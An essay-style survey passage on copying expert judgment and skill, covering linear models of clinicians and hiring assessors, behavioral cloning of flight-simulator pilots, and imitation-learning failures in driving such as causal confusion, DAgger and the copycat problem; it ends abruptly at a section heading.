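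More recent evidence comes from hiring. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used the records of 847 candidates for management jobs, in three datasets from two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had given each candidate an overall rating based on scores for seven qualities, such as leadership and communication. These ratings correlated with later job performance at 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13. Overall scores computed with random positive weights, the same for every candidate, had average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. They beat the psychologists' ratings in 77% of 10,000 simulated runs on the first dataset and in every run on the other two. When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for each candidate, the average correlations fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12.

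Consistency matters a great deal here, but the study pooled the judgments of 23 to 30 assessors in each dataset, because each had seen too few candidates to be analyzed separately. Assessors who each used steady but different weights would look inconsistent when pooled, so the results can't show how much any one of them would have gained from a model.

The objection holds for the average psychologist in Goldberg's study, but not for all of them. Dawes found that only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights with their own ratings. Adding each model's lead over its psychologist to that psychologist's score, both from Goldberg's figures, shows that about 11 of the models beat equal weights. The best model scored 0.43, against 0.34 for equal weights.

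Weights also mattered more on the MMPI than the argument about overlapping cues suggests. That argument requires cues to be positively correlated once they are all scored to point the same way. Goldberg's simple formula, which reached 0.44, adds three scores and subtracts two. It adds the schizophrenia score (Sc) and subtracts another (Pt), yet Ganzach's figures show a correlation of 0.77 between them. The formula therefore relies on the difference between the two scores, which depends heavily on their relative weights.

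An employer with no record of outcomes can't tell which psychologist to copy, the one whose model reaches 0.43 or the one whose model reaches 0.16. Goldberg looked for another way to choose and found that neither a psychologist's consistency nor agreement with the group reliably identified the best.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Ganzach identified part of what the psychologists knew that their models left out. Suppose two patients have the same average on two scales that indicate psychosis, but one scores moderately on both and the other scores very high on one and low on the other. A sum with equal weights gives them the same score. The second patient is more likely to be psychotic, because a single strong symptom was enough for the diagnosis. The psychologists' ratings reflected this, and the psychologists who gave more weight to such *scatter* among the psychotic scales had higher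 values of C.

When Ganzach added scatter among the psychotic scales and among the neurotic ones to the best linear formula, its validity on new patients rose from 0.44 to 0.46. When the two sets of patients switched roles, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45. These gains are small, but researchers had failed for decades to beat that formula. Goldberg had earlier tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used, and no more of them worked than would be expected by chance. Ganzach found the useful rule in the psychologists' ratings, as one would expect if some of their skill was tacit. He had also found a nonlinear rule in the ratings that was not useful, because it had no counterpart in the diagnoses.

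A linear model can also fail because its builder enters the cues in the wrong form. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their models 72%, and most officers beat their own models. But some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can distort a regression. Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, and 72% of the models then beat their officers. In the original equations, a ratio of 40 necessarily counted ten times as much as a ratio of 4, which is presumably not how the officers had weighed it.

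Information that never reaches the model is harder to make up for. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies without the information that he has just broken his leg. Psychologists still call such rare, decisive facts "broken-leg" cues. Goldberg's psychologists could not use any because they saw only each patient's 11 scores. The adjuster who hears a caller hesitate has a chance to use one. But people also treat facts as decisive when they are not, and Yu and Kuncel point out that their assessors did worse than fixed random weights even though they may have had résumés and personal impressions to draw on.

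Reviews of many studies suggest how often the person's extra knowledge matters. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The average validity was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the models fitted to their judgments. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues, so the averages reflect laboratory tasks more than professional work. The models' figure is also G·Rₑ calculated on the cases used to fit them, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test a model.

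C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. The model's lead was smaller for experts and for people who found or assessed their own cues. Professionals usually have some expertise and gather their own information, so these results are a reason not to expect large gains from copying them.

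*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only realistic tasks in which the judges received no feedback. Models outperformed the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. Their advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Weather forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall did as well as their models. The models' clearest losses were to clinicians estimating intelligence from summaries of the Rorschach inkblot test, who did better by 0.14 and 0.17. Five students beat their models by 0.19 on the same task, so the clinicians' advantage probably comes from how the cues combine on that test and has little to do with expertise.

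### Language models in place of the regression

A modern model could learn Ganzach's scatter rule from the ratings without being told it, and it can read case notes that a regression can't. Recent tests of such models mostly measure agreement with people. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) describes automated judges fitted to experts' assessments of how AI systems report the news. On the quality of sources, the automated judge scored 0.81 and 0.97 against the experts' consensus, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The fitted judges did much better than general-purpose models not fitted to the experts. But because the test used the experts' consensus as the standard, it could not show a model outperforming the experts.

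*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) comes closer to copying individuals. It gave language models one to eight of an annotator's past judgments of how harmless or helpful AI responses were, and asked them to predict that annotator's other judgments. With eight examples, the models were 50.1% accurate on harmlessness and 52.5% on helpfulness, compared with 46.0% and 48.3% when the examples came from other annotators. With a single example there was no such advantage on harmlessness, so the models did pick up something individual as they saw more examples.

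On items where most annotators agreed on a label, the models matched the individual's harmlessness label 49.0% of the time, averaged across the different numbers of examples. Always guessing that person's most common label would have scored 50.2%. The majority label of three annotators matched the individual 79.8% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the individual's own vote was one of the three. These people were annotators, not seasoned professionals, and eight judgments are very few to learn from, compared with 33 in Goldberg's smallest samples.

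## Three flight-simulator pilots and the autopilots made from their logs

Goldberg's psychologists rated one patient at a time, and a bad rating didn't affect the next one. In flying, each action changes the situation the pilot faces next. A pilot who pulls the stick back too far ends up high and slow, and has to carry on from there. An autopilot copied from a pilot also has to carry on from wherever its own mistakes leave the plane.

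Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, began copying people at tasks of this kind in the 1960s. He and R. A. Chambers recorded a person balancing a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their program sorted the possible situations into boxes, counted the person's left and right pushes in each box, and then always made the more frequent push. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), Michie quotes their 1969 argument that such a copy could outperform its trainer because the person's errors would be "averaged out." Someone who pushes the right way 90% of the time in every box has a 35% chance of making ten correct pushes in a row (0.9¹⁰), while the copy makes the right push every time. But the copy is always wrong in any box where the person is usually wrong.

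Michie and his colleagues later named the technique behavioral cloning, and its best-known early test used a flight simulator. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, including Michie, recorded three volunteers who each flew a simulated Cessna 30 times. Every flight followed the same seven-stage plan: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left to head back, line up with the runway, descend, and land.

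*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the logging procedure. Each time a volunteer moved the control stick (a computer mouse) or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator stored the new setting along with the aircraft's position, speed and angles. A flight could produce up to 1,000 of these records, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000.

The team could not tell from the logs which state of the aircraft a volunteer was responding to with each action. People need at least a second to respond to something sudden, so a pilot who moves the stick is responding to an earlier state. Pilots also anticipate events and prepare a response before anything has happened. The team therefore paired every action with the state of the aircraft a fixed time earlier, and later made the autopilot wait equally long before acting.

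A program called C4.5 then turned the log into *decision trees*, which choose an action through a series of tests, such as whether the airspeed is above a certain value. Each autopilot had 28 trees, one for each of four controls in each of the seven stages. The elevators tip the nose up or down, the rollers bank the aircraft, and the other two controls are thrust and flaps. The autopilots learned how to handle these controls from the volunteers, but the team gave them the flight plan, using hand-written code to set when one stage ended and the next began.

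### One autopilot per pilot

The team built a separate autopilot from each volunteer's flights because pilots can fly the same plan in different ways. For example, a pilot can hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, since a faster aircraft gets more lift, or by continually adjusting the elevators. Bain and Sammut call using the throttle the preferred method.

Either method works by itself. But C4.5 built the thrust tree and the elevator tree separately, so if the pilots' logs had been pooled, the two trees could have followed different pilots. When the aircraft sank, the autopilot might have added thrust and raised the nose, or done neither. Michie cites a review by Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko of cloning in four tasks (pole balancing, flying, scheduling telephone lines and operating a crane). It found that in each task the best copies came from a single person's records.

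Pooling worked in a more recent study, though. Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, collected 472 attempts at three aerobatic maneuvers from 25 amateurs, to avoid the bias of using only one or two people. Neural networks trained on the pooled attempts flew all three maneuvers, sometimes better than the people did. Pilots can probably vary less in how they fly these maneuvers than in how they fly a whole flight, because each maneuver has a prescribed shape, such as half a loop followed by half a roll. Everyone also flew at full throttle, so the networks had to learn only two controls.

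### A rule that worked and a rule that would not

One volunteer's log produced this rule for the elevators during takeoff:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the stick level.
- If it is at 4 degrees or below and the aircraft is not moving, keep the stick level.
- If it is at 4 degrees or below and the aircraft is moving, pull back hard.

At the start of the runway, the second line applies and the autopilot leaves the stick alone. Once the aircraft is rolling, the third line applies and the autopilot pulls the stick back. It stops pulling when the nose passes 4 degrees, but because of the built-in delay the nose keeps rising to about 11 degrees, close to where the volunteer usually had it. The 4-degree threshold makes sense only with the delay. A volunteer explaining the takeoff would more likely have mentioned 11 degrees than 4, if they gave a number at all.

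Two trees could also produce a coordinated turn, although they were not linked and neither contained anything about coordination. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft, and the elevator tree pulled the stick back once the bank passed a certain angle.

C4.5 selects variables only by how well they predict the action, so it could produce a tree that gets cause and effect backward. For example, thrust drives airspeed, but if the two rose and fell together in the log, the tree could learn to set thrust according to airspeed. An autopilot that applied high thrust only at high speed could then stay on the runway indefinitely, because it would need high thrust to reach that speed. Researchers later studied this kind of causal confusion in self-driving cars.

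The flight data were noisy, so the team *pruned* its trees, cutting off branches that added little to their predictions. Pruning takes no account of causes, so it could remove a sound test and keep one that reversed cause and effect. People could guard against such errors better by reading the trees and watching the autopilots fly. The team pruned each tree until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest version that worked. The finished autopilots therefore reflected both the log and the team's selection for staying in the air.

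### Smoother than the original

The autopilots flew very smoothly, which the team took as another instance of the clean-up effect that Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie first noted in pole balancing in 1990. Bain and Sammut explain that any volunteer's log contains inconsistent actions, as well as corrections needed only because the volunteer had stopped paying attention. Pruning removes the branches that fit these actions, much as a regression dropped the psychologists' random slips.

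This observation was informal, as the team did not measure how much steadier the autopilots were than the volunteers. Pruning is also only one possible reason for the difference. The autopilot set each control to the average of its last several commands to keep it from jumping between positions, which would have smoothed the flight under almost any set of rules.

Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, did measure the effect. One of the two flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16 fighter, each with its own target altitude, bank angle and final heading. They built copies from half of the flights with two tree-building programs, C4.5 and CART, and recorded how far the pilot and the copies strayed from the targets on average. These are the results for the other half:

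| Average deviation from target | Pilot | C4.5 copy | CART copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (feet) | 21 | 34 | 14 |
| Climb rate (feet per minute) | 194 | 94 | 104 |
| Bank angle (degrees) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The CART copy was steadier than the pilot on all three measures, and the C4.5 copy on two. But Camacho and Brazdil gave these copies more help than the 1992 autopilots had: the deviation from the target altitude as an input, and a built-in strategy of making a correction, waiting for its effect and correcting again. Some of the improvement may come from that strategy rather than from leaving out the pilot's slips.

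Steadier control is also not always what the task requires. Michie describes a version of the pole-and-cart game in which players scored mainly by steering the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A copy made from an expert's play kept the pole upright more consistently than the expert did, but scored badly. The expert's small errors and corrections had been carrying the cart across the middle. The copy did not reproduce those errors and had no information about the score, so it kept the pole balanced while the cart stayed on one side.

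### Why good pilots can make bad teachers

Bain and Sammut warn that a copy can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. A very good pilot may therefore be a poor teacher, because a pilot who rarely gets far off course leaves few examples of recovery in the log. The copy will need those examples when it eventually drifts a little, through a gust or an error of its own. A clumsier pilot who often drifts off course and recovers may teach it more. This complicates the employer's natural plan of recording the best person on the staff.

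Freitas and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained only on the best attempts. Dropping the worst tenth or quarter generally helped. When they kept only the best 60%, the copy of one maneuver, the Half Cuban Eight, scored better than any other version, but it would start the maneuver only at close to 200 knots. The volunteers had been told that 140 knots was enough, and the aircraft's top speed was 240. The copy of another maneuver got worse, perhaps because the remaining examples were too similar.

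The log left out some of the information the volunteers used. For the descent, they had a hint to pick an *aiming point* near the start of the runway and fly toward it. The simulator recorded the aircraft's distance from the runway, its height and its heading, but not where the volunteer was looking or which spot the volunteer had picked. C4.5 therefore built the landing program from distances and angles, and the program ran to 8,542 lines of code for 8,428 recorded examples. Code of this kind somewhat exaggerates the size of a tree, but the program still seems closer to a stored copy of the volunteer's landings than to a summary of them.

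Early descriptions of the clones were optimistic. Michie (1993), in *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, credited them with a "run-time dependability beyond the capacities of their human exemplars." Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, described an F-16 autopilot, built from 72 learned behaviors, that controlled the aircraft more tightly than the pilot it was cloned from. In 1995 the same two researchers published "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2). Camacho and Brazdil write that the 1992 Cessna experiments and the 1994 F-16 experiments both revealed a lack of robustness.

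Both statements about the F-16 could be true, since a copy can hold a familiar course more tightly than its pilot and still fail when conditions change. Urbančič and Bratko's review had similarly concluded that the copies in all four tasks coped badly with changes to the task, and that a given set of records was not guaranteed to yield a working copy. Camacho and Brazdil later attributed the weakness partly to a lack of variety in the recorded flights. They also suspected that the copies didn't work as people do, because a copy had to store a control setting for every kind of situation, whereas a person makes a rough correction and adjusts it.

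Measuring how closely a copy agreed with the pilot did not reveal this kind of weakness. Camacho and Brazdil made a third copy that used linear equations, and on flights it was not trained on, it predicted the pilot's control movements slightly better than the CART copy did. But they could not get it to complete the 90 missions. In situations outside the range of the log, its equations could produce very large control movements, which made the aircraft unstable.

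One way to obtain the missing examples of recovery is to let the autopilot fly and record a person correcting it. Bain and Sammut describe Parvaz, a system developed by G. M. Shiraz, in which a trainer watches the autopilot and steps in when it goes wrong. The trainer can add a rule or take over the controls and demonstrate. To help the trainer write the rule, Parvaz displays the current instrument readings beside those from the case that produced the faulty rule, and the trainer marks the differences that matter.

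Shiraz's subjects, some of them complete novices, could state rules for most of the flight. For the hardest parts, especially the landing, some found it easier to take over the controls and show what to do. Evidently, people can explain only some of the skills a flight requires. Someone building an autopilot can learn those skills from an interview and the rest from a recording.

### Learning what the pilot was aiming for

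The 1992 autopilots had no representation of goals. A decision tree might pull the stick back at a certain height and speed, but it didn't represent the climb this was meant to produce, so it couldn't find another way to climb in an unfamiliar situation. Bain and Sammut tried to fix this with GRAIL, a method that learns two sets of rules from a pilot's log.

The first set covers goals. In one example, the rules say how high the nose should be at each point of the takeoff. Between about 68 and 1,919 feet the target is 10 degrees, above that it falls to 4 degrees, and just short of 2,000 feet it falls to 2. The second set covers the effects of the controls, such as how fast the nose rises or falls at each elevator setting:

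| Elevator setting | Change in nose angle (tenths of a degree per second) |
|---|---|
| −0.28 | +3 |
| −0.19 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| +0.9 | −1 |

Suppose the aircraft is at 1,000 feet with its nose at 9.7 degrees. The goal rules give a target of 10 degrees, so the nose has to rise by three tenths of a degree. GRAIL selects the effect closest to +3 and applies the elevator setting that produces it, −0.28. A fraction of a second later it repeats the calculation, and when the nose reaches 10 degrees it centers the elevators. If a gust pushes the nose down, the target stays the same and GRAIL brings the nose back up, even if the pilot met no gusts in the recorded flights.

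Effects rules also run from control to result, the right causal direction, so an autopilot that uses them should not wait for speed before applying thrust. However, the effects of thrust were harder to learn, and Bain and Sammut did not yet have satisfactory rules for them. Airspeed responds to the throttle more slowly than the nose responds to the elevators, and its response depends on the angle of the aircraft.

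They compared GRAIL with the 1992 method on the first and last parts of the flight:

| | Takeoff, 1992 method | Takeoff, GRAIL | Landing, 1992 method | Landing, GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 221 | 65 | 8,542 | 680 |
| Recorded flights | 30 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Examples | 1,804 | 1,014 | 8,428 | 3,072 |

GRAIL learned to take off from one flight, where the older method used thirty. The saving in data is less than thirtyfold, because GRAIL sampled the flight about five times a second, whereas the older method recorded only changes to the controls. GRAIL also could not yet land. It approached the runway reasonably well but did not match the older autopilot after that. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to cope better with varied starting conditions but had not shown that it did.

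GRAIL's goals are also limited. They record the nose angle the pilot was holding at a given height, but not why the pilot held it or what the pilot would give up to keep it. Later researchers went further with helicopter pilots by inferring a reward function.

Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, developed the same division further on a more realistic simulator. Their system learned the goal settings separately from the skill of reaching them, and allowed for the pilot's reaction time and habit of anticipating the next goal. It flew its maneuvers in turbulence and could reuse them on a flight path that included new maneuvers. The 1992 trees could not be reused this way because each belonged to one stage of one plan.

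A year later, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* (2004), asked three pilots to fly a circuit through eight square "windows" in the simulated sky. The windows were meant to guide the pilots, but they also let the simulator record the direction of the point each pilot was flying toward, which the 1992 log had lacked. The learning program extracted a two-rule strategy from some of the flights. The farther the window lies to one side, the more steeply the pilot banks toward it, and the higher it lies, the more the pilot raises the nose.

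These rules give directions without amounts, so the team filled in the amounts at random and added some common sense, such as keeping the wings level when the window is straight ahead. Of 50 autopilots made this way, 27 completed the circuit or nearly did. The team then took ten that had flown it perfectly and tested them in conditions the pilots had never faced. All ten coped with turbulence, at least in part, and eight coped with a changed route that included a climbing right turn, although the pilots had only turned left.

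These autopilots lose much of what distinguished the individual pilots. Like Dawes's random weights, they preserve only the direction of each influence, not its size. An autopilot that banked 1.8 degrees for every degree the window was to one side completed the circuit, and one that banked 3 degrees also did well, so how steeply a particular pilot liked to turn hardly mattered. The autopilots did preserve one difference between the pilots. The more experienced pilot used the flaps, which a beginner had left alone, and the rules learned from his flights lowered the nose when the flaps were out.

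## Driving: copies that act on the wrong cue

The simulator autopilots failed when they left their pilots' usual paths, partly because the logs held few examples of recovery. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University had already foreseen this problem for road driving in *ALVINN* (1988). The paper describes a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a laser range finder and a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct steering direction, and it followed a 400-meter path through campus woodland at half a meter per second. He hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that the network would also need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

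A good driver rarely drifts off course, so a network trained on that driving sees few examples of how to recover. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. While a person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour, the software shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimeters, producing 14 extra images in which the van seemed to be too far left or right. For each extra image, it also changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back. In about five minutes, some 50 camera images became 750 training examples, and the network could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on stretches of road it had not seen.

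The network learned to steer from the middle of the road by copying the driver, but it learned every recovery from examples that Pomerleau computed using geometry. The van's corrections therefore don't show how that driver corrects a drift.

Pomerleau also had to protect the network from the driver's mistakes. He kept 200 scenes in memory and replaced 15 of them each time a new camera image arrived. Ten were the scenes the network already handled best, so that a long straight stretch would not displace scenes of curves. He chose the other five at random because the network could not fit the driver's momentary steering errors, which would otherwise have accumulated in memory.

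### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much damage a copy's errors can do. Suppose a run lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the car is off the road, for example). Let e be the copy's average chance per step of departing from the expert, measured in situations on the expert's own path.

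With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the copy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, so about one run in ten goes wrong. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the copy somewhere the log doesn't cover, and it pays the full cost at every step from then on. A mistake at the first step costs 100, and one at the last step costs 1. If mistakes are equally likely throughout, they cost about 50 each, which adds about 5 to the average cost of a run. If they all come at the start, they cost up to 100 each and add 10. In general:

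extra cost of cloning ≤ eT mistakes × T steps each = eT²

A copy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time sounds excellent, but this limit quadruples whenever the run becomes twice as long.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and a program trains a copy on the log as usual. Then the copy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labeled situations to the log, trains a new copy on all the data, and repeats the process with the new copy driving.

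The limit for this method comes from comparing a series of runs. The expert drives the first run alone, the copy takes the first step of the second and the expert the rest, the copy takes the first two steps of the third, and so on. Each extra step for the copy brings a chance e of a mistake. If the expert can always correct a mistake at an extra cost of at most u, each of these steps adds at most ue. Over T steps the total is at most ueT, which is 0.1 in the example when u is 1, a hundredth of the limit for cloning. But if a mistake sends the car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the limit is eT² again.

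The two limits use different error rates. For DAgger, e is the error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches. This rate may be higher than the rate on the expert's path, because one policy has to fit a wider range of situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary cloning of a person's steering did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the copy almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its log had no examples of what to do when standing next to one.

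More data from the same expert need not help, then, if the expert keeps visiting the same situations.

The quadratic penalty does not always apply to cloning. If the copy gets back to familiar situations within k steps of a mistake, each mistake adds at most k to the total error, and the limit is ekT. With k = 5, that is 0.5 in the example. The penalty also matters less when earlier actions hardly affect later inputs. Ross and colleagues had programs read handwritten words letter by letter, using each guess to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%, since most of the information was in the image of the letter.

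In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) look for problems that are too hard for plain cloning but still solvable. Their corrections require that no situation be more than a fixed number of times as common in the copy's runs as in the expert's log, and that the expert be able to undo a mistake in one step. If that fixed number is 10, the copy's error rate on its own path is at most 10e. With u = 1, the limit is then 10eT, which is 1 in the example and grows in proportion to T. They acknowledge that one-step recovery is often a very strong requirement. For example, a driver could not correct a skid in one step.

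### The brake light

A copy can also go wrong by relying on the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive from the same log. One receives a picture of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes.

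Braking lasts for a while, so the light is already on in most pictures of the driver braking. The first network can therefore predict braking from the light and make little use of the pedestrian in front of the car. When the network has to drive, though, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake until the light comes on. (The 1992 tree that might have waited for speed before applying thrust had the same circular fault.) The second network has less information but drives better, because it has to base its braking on the pedestrian.

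Testing a copy on held-back parts of the log does not reveal the problem, because the light is just as good a predictor there. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an example from a study led by Dequan Wang, in which two networks drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of them received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-back driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
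| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted the expert better drove worse on all three other measures. The collision counts varied widely, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. They added the expert's previous action to the copy's input in five standard control tasks and video games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The copies still predicted held-back actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, the copy given the number predicted the expert better but played worse.

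### Choosing among possible causes

De Haan and colleagues propose first treating every piece of information as a possible cause of the expert's action. Three pieces (the pedestrian, the traffic light and the brake light) give eight combinations, from none to all three. Each combination is a candidate *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to the action.

A single network learns all the policies together. Eight policies could each have their own network, but 30 pieces of information give more than a billion combinations. For each training example, the program picks a combination at random, blanks out everything that isn't in it, and gives the network a list of the blanked-out pieces. After training, anyone can get the policy for a particular combination by giving the network the list for that combination.

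The second step is to choose among these policies. In one version, the program runs a mixture of them, finds the situations where their actions differ most, and queries the expert about what to do there. The actions would differ when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off, because the policy that uses only the light would drive on. The program then gives more weight to the policies that predict the expert's answers. This resembles testing the insurance adjuster's copy by removing the second reviewer's code.

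The other version needs no expert. The program runs one policy for a whole episode, such as one game, and records the total score. After each episode, it uses linear regression to estimate how much each piece of information raises or lowers the score. It then chooses which combination to try next based on these estimates, so it doesn't have to try them all.

This second version was tested on two control tasks, getting a car up a hill and making a simulated one-legged robot hop. On both, it needed only tens of episodes to perform almost as well as copies that were never given the previous action, and it identified the true causes. A rival method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping task. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks. DAgger needed hundreds of answers from the expert to reach similar scores on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping task.

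Video games were harder because a screen doesn't come divided into possible causes. De Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, treating each number as a possible cause. The version that used scores then removed the harm done by the visible previous action in two of the three games and reduced it in the third. Asking the expert did not work on the games. The method also depends on each input carrying a single piece of information. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of the hill task so that each number mixed several, the average score after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165.

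All of these experts were synthetic, and the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. Choosing by score also selects the policy that performs best, which might not use the same information as the expert. If an expert habitually relied on useless information, choosing by score would tend to remove that habit, while questioning the expert would tend to preserve it.

### Doing the same thing again

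Real driving data contain misleading cues that nobody put there on purpose. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and found that some of the cars stopped and never started again. They call this the *inertia problem*. A network needs to know the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. But in the training data, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary the next moment, so the network learns to associate low speed with no throttle.

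A car waiting 30 seconds at a red light shows why a copy might learn this rule. If the simulator records ten moments a second, the log contains 300 decisions, and the driver stays put in 299 of them. A copy that never drives off is right 99.7% of the time. Similarly, if an insurance adjuster's log records the status of every open file each day, a copy could learn to leave claims open from a claim that stays open for 29 days and closes on the thirtieth.

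Codevilla and colleagues compared copies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The copies trained on only 10 hours produced most of the best results, especially in dense traffic and in towns or weather absent from the training data. With more data, a larger share of runs failed because the car stood still. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours mainly added more of these and relatively few of the rare events that call for something else.

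As a partial remedy, the team made the network estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose an action, so that it would learn visual signs of when cars move. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so these failures did not come from human error. The copies' driving also depended on chance. The team trained two networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. One had more collisions and seemed to have learned a less general way of braking, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. An employer who saw only one of them might have thought the expert drove that way too.

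Speed is only one clue to what the driver has just been doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a more general *copycat problem*, in which a copy infers the expert's previous action from recent observations and repeats it. They expect this problem when the expert's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the previous action. For example, two successive camera images show whether the car has been moving.

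They tested whether copies repeat themselves too much by trying to predict each action of six simulated robots from the nine before it. If a copy does, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were on all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the average squared prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the copy, about 38 times smaller. For a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the copy's error was about three times smaller, and some of the copied runners never left their starting position. The copies also tended to perform worst on the tasks where they were most predictable compared with their experts.

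These results complicate the clean-up effect, because a copycat is also more consistent than its expert. But it omits the expert's responses to new events rather than random slips. An employer who finds a copy more consistent than the professional therefore has to check what the copy leaves out.

To keep the copy from simply repeating the expert's previous action, Wen and colleagues add a second network that predicts that action from the copy's internal summary of the situation. They train the copy to make this prediction less accurate. The second network also receives the correct next action, because the previous and next actions are often the same for good reason. Information shared by the two actions therefore doesn't improve the prediction, so training doesn't push the copy to discard it. The team reports significant improvements across its tasks.

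Pomerleau had taken a simpler precaution in 1988. His network received an input indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and had to output whether it was lighter or darker in the current one. The answer rarely changed between images, so he set that input to random values early in training to keep the network from just copying it.

### The cue or the feedback?

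De Haan and colleagues argue that much of the trouble other researchers attribute to distribution shift is really causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues disagree and identify the root cause as feedback, meaning that the copy's own actions help determine what it sees next. On their account, relying on the brake light is a symptom, and the problem to fix is the mismatch between the expert's situations and the ones the copy creates for itself.

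If the first network only predicted when a human driver would brake, the brake light would remain a good cue. The cue fails only once the network controls the car. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that misleading cues can be harmless as long as training and use involve the same situations.

However, a copy can fail through feedback without any identifiable misleading cue, as when the kart fell off its track because the demonstrations had not shown its copy how to recover. A misleading cue can also cause failure without feedback. If a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl, it may learn to reach for the space beside the bowl. It then misses when somebody moves the bowl, although none of its own actions caused the change. The Grand Theft Auto study is also evidence that feedback is not the whole explanation. Its demonstrations included deliberate disturbances to the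 expert's driving, an approach similar to DAgger, yet the network that received its recent path as input still drove worse.

A builder who blames the cue will look for a way to hide or identify it, while one who blames feedback will train the copy for the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger can help with both. If the expert says to brake for a pedestrian while the brake light is off, that answer adds a situation missing from the training data and also contradicts the brake-light rule. But DAgger requires the expert's time, and de Haan and colleagues point out that nobody may be willing to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained copy gets into.

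Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, consider this family of failures a persistent hazard, whichever name researchers use for it. They know of no specialized fix shown to carry over from one instance to another.

### Recording more than the action

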